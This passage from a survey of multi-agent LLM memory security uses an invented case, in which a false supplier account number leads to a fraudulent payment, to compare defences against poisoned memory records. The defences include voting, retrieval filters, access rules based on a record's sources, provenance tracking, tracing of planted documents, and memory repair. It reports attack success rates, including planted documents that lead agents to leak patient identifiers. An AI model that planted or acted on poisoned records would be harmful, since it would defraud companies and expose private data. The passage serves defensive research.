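An attacker with one record therefore succeeds at most 41.5% of the time. In a pool of 20, the chance per draw falls to 1/4 and the limit to 10.4%. The measured rates, each from 450 trials, were slightly lower, at 37.8% and 8.0%.

The protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds records. With three false records and ten genuine ones, the limit is 94.5%, and the measured rate was 92.7%. To keep the limit at 10% or less, the pool must hold about 19 records for each planted one. A company would have to know how many records an attacker could plant, and it might need to strictly restrict how much each user can write.

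The proof covers malicious answers that win a majority, but the software picks the most common of three labels. This leaves a small gap in the proof, because two malicious answers out of five can tie with two correct ones if the fifth is neither.

A larger problem is that a judging model that sees only a question and an answer cannot determine whether Northgate's account ends in 4417 or 9032. If it could, the company could rely on the judge instead of a vote. The software could group answers by meaning without deciding which is true, but counting identical wording does not work. In a small test, the attacker won 93.3% of votes that compared exact wording and 13.3% of votes that used the judge's labels. The malicious answers repeated the same claim, while the harmless ones varied.

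Random draws can leave out true records as well as false ones. If only one record in a pool of 20 gives Northgate's true account, three draws in four will omit it. The agent may then give no account at all, which does not count as a successful attack. In the paper's tests, the share of harmless questions answered correctly fell only from 90% to 85%, perhaps because other records also helped. Each question needed ten model calls instead of one.

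*SMSR* also compares its method with a simplified version of A-MemGuard, which allowed 3.8% of attacks to succeed, against 8.0% for SMSR. The simplified version compared an answer from memory with one from the model's general knowledge, and used the general-knowledge answer if they differed. The questions concerned an invented company's private policies, which no model could know. The simplified version might therefore have discarded true policies too, but the paper does not report its accuracy on harmless questions.

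### What checks cost when nobody attacks

Most of an agent's work involves no attacker, so even a low rate of mistaken rejections can matter more in daily use than the attacks a defence prevents. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured these side effects by running four simple defences on long, ordinary conversations with no planted records.

Two of the defences, a search for suspicious phrases and a check of sources, never blocked anything. The source check could not, because the conversations had no source labels and the software treated every message as the user's own. A language model that screened messages before storage blocked 0.4% of them.

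Another filter used the same model to judge each record at retrieval. It rejected only 2.2% of records, but because it judged ten per question, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. The filter judged a record again each time it was retrieved, so it could repeat a mistaken rejection.

An independent annotator reviewed 50 of the rejected records, and Bhowmik decided the four unclear cases. Only two rejections had any basis in the record's content. Of the other 48 rejections, 26 removed a record relevant to the question. In three of those 26 cases, the agent gave a wrong answer where the undefended agent had been right.

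Overall accuracy did not measurably change, though the test could have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. The retrieval filter added 3.0% to the number of tokens, and all four defences together added 4.5%. These increases are much smaller than SMSR's tenfold increase in calls, but Bhowmik did not test whether the four defences stop attacks.

The retrieval filter may have made so many mistakes because it read each record without the question or the original message. Bhowmik suggests giving the filter both, which would use more tokens, but did not test this.

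## Limiting access, tracing sources and repairing memory

Some false records will get past any check that a company can afford to run. The damage they do depends on which agents can read them, whether anyone can trace their source, and how completely the company can remove them.

### Separate stores for users and roles

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* suggests granting access by role as a compromise between one shared store and fully separate ones. For example, a project manager's agent could read summaries of a developer agent's work but not the code changes.

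Stores that hold several users' records also need to limit access by user. Lin and colleagues describe experiments with synthetic users in which agents disclosed one user's data to another because retrieval searched everyone's records together. Using separate stores stopped this, as did filtering the search by owner or checking who owned the records it returned.

Such a filter only works if the software applies it to every read. Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing*, documentation from a database company, warns that storing a user identifier with a record does not automatically restrict who can read it. One of the product's searches accepts a session identifier but does not filter by it. Neo4j also advises against filtering a short list of results after the search. Suppose the reporting agent searches for Northgate on behalf of a warehouse clerk, and the search returns only the top two records,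 both belonging to Helen Marsh, the finance director. Filtering those results leaves nothing, even if the third-best record was the clerk's own. *AIM* (2026), a memory design for several agents and users, restricts the search index itself, so the search never considers other people's private records.

The user's identity has to come from a login, not a display name. In *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026), access depends on accounts authenticated through OpenID Connect, a common login standard. Owners control a workspace, stewards can edit it, and viewers can query it and add their own data but cannot change the original. The workspace also leaves out conversations, reasoning and tool logs, which removes places where private data could leak but also prevents colleagues from learning from the failed attempts recorded there.

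These restrictions can make agents less useful. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark with 91 multi-party episodes and 2,218 checkpoints, found a consistent tension between useful answers, access control and deletion. Lin and colleagues describe another test in which a policy on what an agent could recall reduced leaks, but the agent also shared less of the information it was allowed to share.

### Access that depends on a record's sources

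Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, propose a more precise rule for sharing. Private records stay with the user they came from. For the rest, the software keeps track of which agents each user may use and which resources, such as mailboxes and databases, each agent may use. Every record permanently carries its time, its user, the agents that contributed to it, A(m), and the resources they used, R(m). An agent a working for user u at time t can read record m only if

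A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)

The user must have permission to use every agent that contributed to the record, and the agent must have access to every resource the record draws on. The software checks old records against current permissions, so if the clerk loses the right to use the payments agent, the clerk also loses access to every record that agent helped to write.

This rule would have stopped the Northgate theft. The intake agent took the false account number, 9032, from the company's mailbox. The payments agent cannot read that mailbox, so it could not have read the record either. The rule restores the separation between reading mail and making payments, which the shared store had removed. But like MAPLE-Guard's promotion check, it would also keep the payments agent from seeing the true number, 4417, and every other fact that suppliers send by e-mail, until an employee entered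 verified details in a system that the agent can use. The same rule could limit what a new subagent inherits, if the software copied only records that the subagent may read.

*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues, partly from the traces of one running system, that access control does not settle which records should be shared at all. The invented company shares every fact about a supplier among its agents. It could instead hold back only bank details until an employee had telephoned the supplier. Each change of account would then take longer, but the agents would still learn at once about late deliveries. This loses much less shared learning than closing the store. It also protects better than the MAMA study's advice to keep agents several steps apart, because a shared store bypasses that separation.

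### Private retrieval from someone else's database

Torra and Bras-Amorós consider agents that rely on a knowledge base run by others. They propose that an agent retrieve entries without revealing which ones, then run its model locally on them.

A standard method with two servers shows how private retrieval can work. Suppose both servers hold the account numbers of three suppliers: 4417 for Northgate, and 2080 and 1235 for two others. The agent picks a random selection of suppliers, say the other two, and asks one server for the sum of their numbers, which is 3,315. It asks the other server for the same selection with Northgate added, which gives 7,732, and subtracts:

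7,732 − 3,315 = 4,417

If the random selection already includes Northgate, the agent leaves Northgate out of the second request instead. Each server receives only a random selection, so neither operator can tell which supplier the agent is asking about, as long as the operators do not share the requests. An operator who falsified Northgate's number on one server would also spoil about half of the answers about other suppliers, making the fraud easier to notice.

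In this simple form, the agent must know which entry it wants, whereas agent memories usually search by similarity. The operators also cannot see which entries agents use, so they cannot use that information to improve the database. Using this method in agent teams is still only a proposal.

### Keeping sources attached to summaries

If the reporting agent turns 20 records into a monthly summary, the summary should list all 20 as its sources, and each record should list its own sources, back to the original e-mail. Only agents with permission to read all the sources should be able to read the summary.

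*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory system in which agents may read a summary only if they may read all its sources. If the intake and payments agents may read one record, and the payments and reporting agents may read another, only the payments agent may read a summary of both. If no agent may read all the sources, only the agent that wrote the summary keeps access to it. A team that summarises often could therefore end up with little that every agent can read.

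MAP-Graph also computes a trust score from a record's whole ancestry and multiplies the record's similarity to the query by that score. Before an agent acts, the software checks the supporting records again and requires a trust score of at least 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for most other actions and 0.85 for high-risk ones. It also blocks any high-risk action that relies on a record with an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor.

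The test used 2,700 synthetic tasks, each with four agent roles. MAP-Graph succeeded on 95.0% of tasks but made exactly the right decision on only 72.7%, apparently because a safe intervention of the wrong kind could still count as a success. It succeeded on 90.2% of harmless tasks, where it had to let the action proceed. Removing the permission filter made the system more useful but let through every unauthorised read that the researchers observed.

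The benchmark supplied the labels for source, trust and risk, but a company would have to assign those labels correctly itself. The software also emptied the memory after every task, so the experiment does not show how well the method works on records that accumulate over months.

### Finding the record behind a failure

Ahad and colleagues, who studied false policy documents in a shared store, tested a way to find the document responsible for a failure. Their method, counterfactual composition testing, first runs the team three times to confirm the failure. It then removes one document at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the team three times after each removal. If the failure disappears in most of the reruns, the method identifies the removed document as the cause.

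On three-agent teams, the method found the planted document in 21 of 25 attack scenarios. In one of the four misses, the failure did not recur in the first runs, and leaving that case out gives 21 of 24, or 87.5%. In the other three, one model kept putting patient identifiers in its reports even without the document. The method raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios. An existing tool that judges documents by their content found none of the planted ones.

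These figures come from the sixth version of the experiment. The five earlier versions found 76% to 84% of the planted documents, and two of them produced a false alarm. Between versions, Ahad and colleagues changed the number of repeated runs and replaced one of the planted documents, so the final result may somewhat overstate performance on new cases.

The search can also be expensive. With 90 genuine documents and one planted one, it could take up to

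3 + 91 × 3 = 276

runs of the whole team, though a document that agents retrieve often should turn up much sooner. In the invented company, the reruns would have to use a copy of the system that cannot make real payments. Because several records contain 9032, the company would also have to test combinations of records, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each additional record.

Ahad and colleagues also built a monitor that looks for documents retrieved by very different queries. It separated all 18 planted documents from 8 genuine ones. Eight genuine documents are too few to show how the monitor would treat a genuine policy that applies to the whole company. The reported scores reach 1.54, but the published formula cannot give more than 1.5 for three queries.

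### Labels that last between sessions

Information-flow control labels data and limits what software may do with it according to the label. FIDES, one such system, keeps its labels only until the session ends. A document that FIDES labels as untrusted in one session can therefore return from memory in a later session without that label.

Ahad and colleagues' version stores the label in the database with the document. When an agent later retrieves a document labelled "external", the software removes phrases that tell agents to include particular data fields. The researchers tested 22 planted documents on each of five models. Their method blocked 107 of the 110 attacks (97.3%) in the later session, while FIDES blocked 9. Those 9 attacks caused no harm in either session. Excluding them, the new method blocked 98 of 101.

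The same paper breaks down 55 other results, which are less encouraging. The method blocked all 24 attacks on financial reports but only 14 of 31 on health records. It blocked 1 of 8 attacks with one model and none of 8 with another. The labels survived in every case, but these two models still inferred from other stored text that they should include patient identifiers. These figures do not fit the paper's claim that the method blocks at least 90% of attacks with every model.

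The method would not have stopped the Northgate theft. The false record contains an account number and no instruction about data fields, so there is nothing for the method to remove. The record may also lack the label, because the intake agent wrote it and nobody uploaded it. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's summary of an external document can lose the label. The company would need software that copies the e-mail's label to every summary, and a rule against paying an account that only external sources confirm.

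### Three ways to repair the Northgate records

Suppose Northgate complains on day 40 that it has not received its money, and the company wants to remove 9032 from its agents' memory.

| Repair | What it leaves behind | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the shared record | The copies in the intake agent's store, the payment record and the monthly summary, and possibly traces in logs and search indexes | Nothing genuine |
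| Delete the original record and all its descendants | The e-mail, and any copy whose source the software did not record | The record of the payment and the whole monthly summary |
| Restore a snapshot from the day before the e-mail | The e-mail, and copies outside the memory system | Everything the team has learned in 40 days |

None of these repairs recovers the stolen payment, and if the e-mail stays in the mailbox, the intake agent may read it and store 9032 again.

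Deleting descendants can destroy a great deal of genuine information. Lin and colleagues tested LinEra, a system that treats everything a model could see while writing a record as a source of that record. If someone deletes a source, encryption makes the contents of all its recorded descendants unreadable. The researchers deleted 1% of the messages in ten long conversations. This erased 73.0% of the derived records when the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had worked through four messages at a time. An answer-quality score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with the shorter ones. Repair therefore destroys much less information when summaries cover fewer messages. Keeping the descendants can also do harm, as the study of harmful skills showed.

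Restoring a snapshot does not require a complete list of descendants, but the company must have made the snapshot before day 1. The payments agent would lose its record of every invoice it has paid since then, and might pay them again. Restoring the snapshot could also bring back an employee's personal data that the company deleted on day 20. ChronoMem, a system for choosing and restoring such snapshots, does not undo actions outside memory.

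Selective repair avoids some of these losses. The company could remove 9032 from the stores that agents search, keep the payment record in an archive for the bank and the police, and have the reporting agent rewrite the summary from the remaining records. Lin and colleagues describe a method that traces which actions depended on a faulty record and recomputes only the affected steps. The method improved immediate recovery and reduced costs, but some faults came back. Leaving these decisions to the agents is risky, because agents in MemSecBench often lost genuine records when asked to repair their own memory.

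### Five requirements for a memory system

Lin and colleagues set out five requirements for judging whether an organisation controls its agents' memory. The table applies them to the three repairs.

| Requirement | What it demands | How the repairs compare |
|---|---|---|
| Write authorisation | Every record has an authenticated source with permission to write it | None of them changes who may write |
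| Visible provenance | An auditor can trace each record through every summary and merge | Essential for deleting descendants, but not for restoring a snapshot |
| Scoped retrieval | A search returns only records that the requester may currently read | Deletion leaves permissions alone, but a snapshot may bring back old ones |
| Rollback | The company can restore an earlier state without undoing later deletions or changes of access | Only a snapshot provides it, and only if the software reapplies those changes |
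| Verified forgetting | After a deletion, tests expose the deleted content no more often than a set limit | Deleting one copy probably fails, and the other repairs need testing |

For verified forgetting, the company would choose the limit in advance and ask the agents about Northgate's account before and after the repair. The questions asked before the repair show whether the test can detect 9032 at all. If none of 200 independent questions reveals the number afterwards, the true rate of disclosure could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The result applies only to the kinds of question the company asked.

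Meeting the requirements would not guarantee that the records are true, because the intake agent has permission to store the false record. An empty memory would also satisfy most of the requirements, so Lin and colleagues add a test of usefulness. The agent must reach a minimum score on permitted tasks, and that minimum must be higher than its score with memory switched off.

Lin and colleagues also compare the published descriptions of two memory systems. The 2025 description of Mem0 specifies no dedicated procedure for authorising writes or for rollback, while the description of MemOS includes source data, access scopes, snapshots and rollback. They say that MemOS's features still need testing against hostile updates and incomplete deletion, and disclose that their survey shares authors with MemOS and MAPLE-Guard.

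Only some of the measures in this section have been tested on teams of agents. Ahad and colleagues tested theirs on teams of three. MAP-Graph was tested with four roles and compared with other systems, including an adapted version of Collaborative Memory. Lin and colleagues describe no team test of LinEra or ChronoMem. Their five requirements are a proposal, as are Cai and colleagues' limits on what subagents inherit.

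Lin and colleagues suggest testing access, provenance and repair together on a project assistant that stores a restricted document for a collaborator. In three versions of the same history, the collaborator keeps access, loses it, or loses it and later regains it. The test would check whether the assistant stops sharing the document when the collaborator loses access and resumes when they regain it. A further version would delete the document, restore an older snapshot, and check whether the document reappears.
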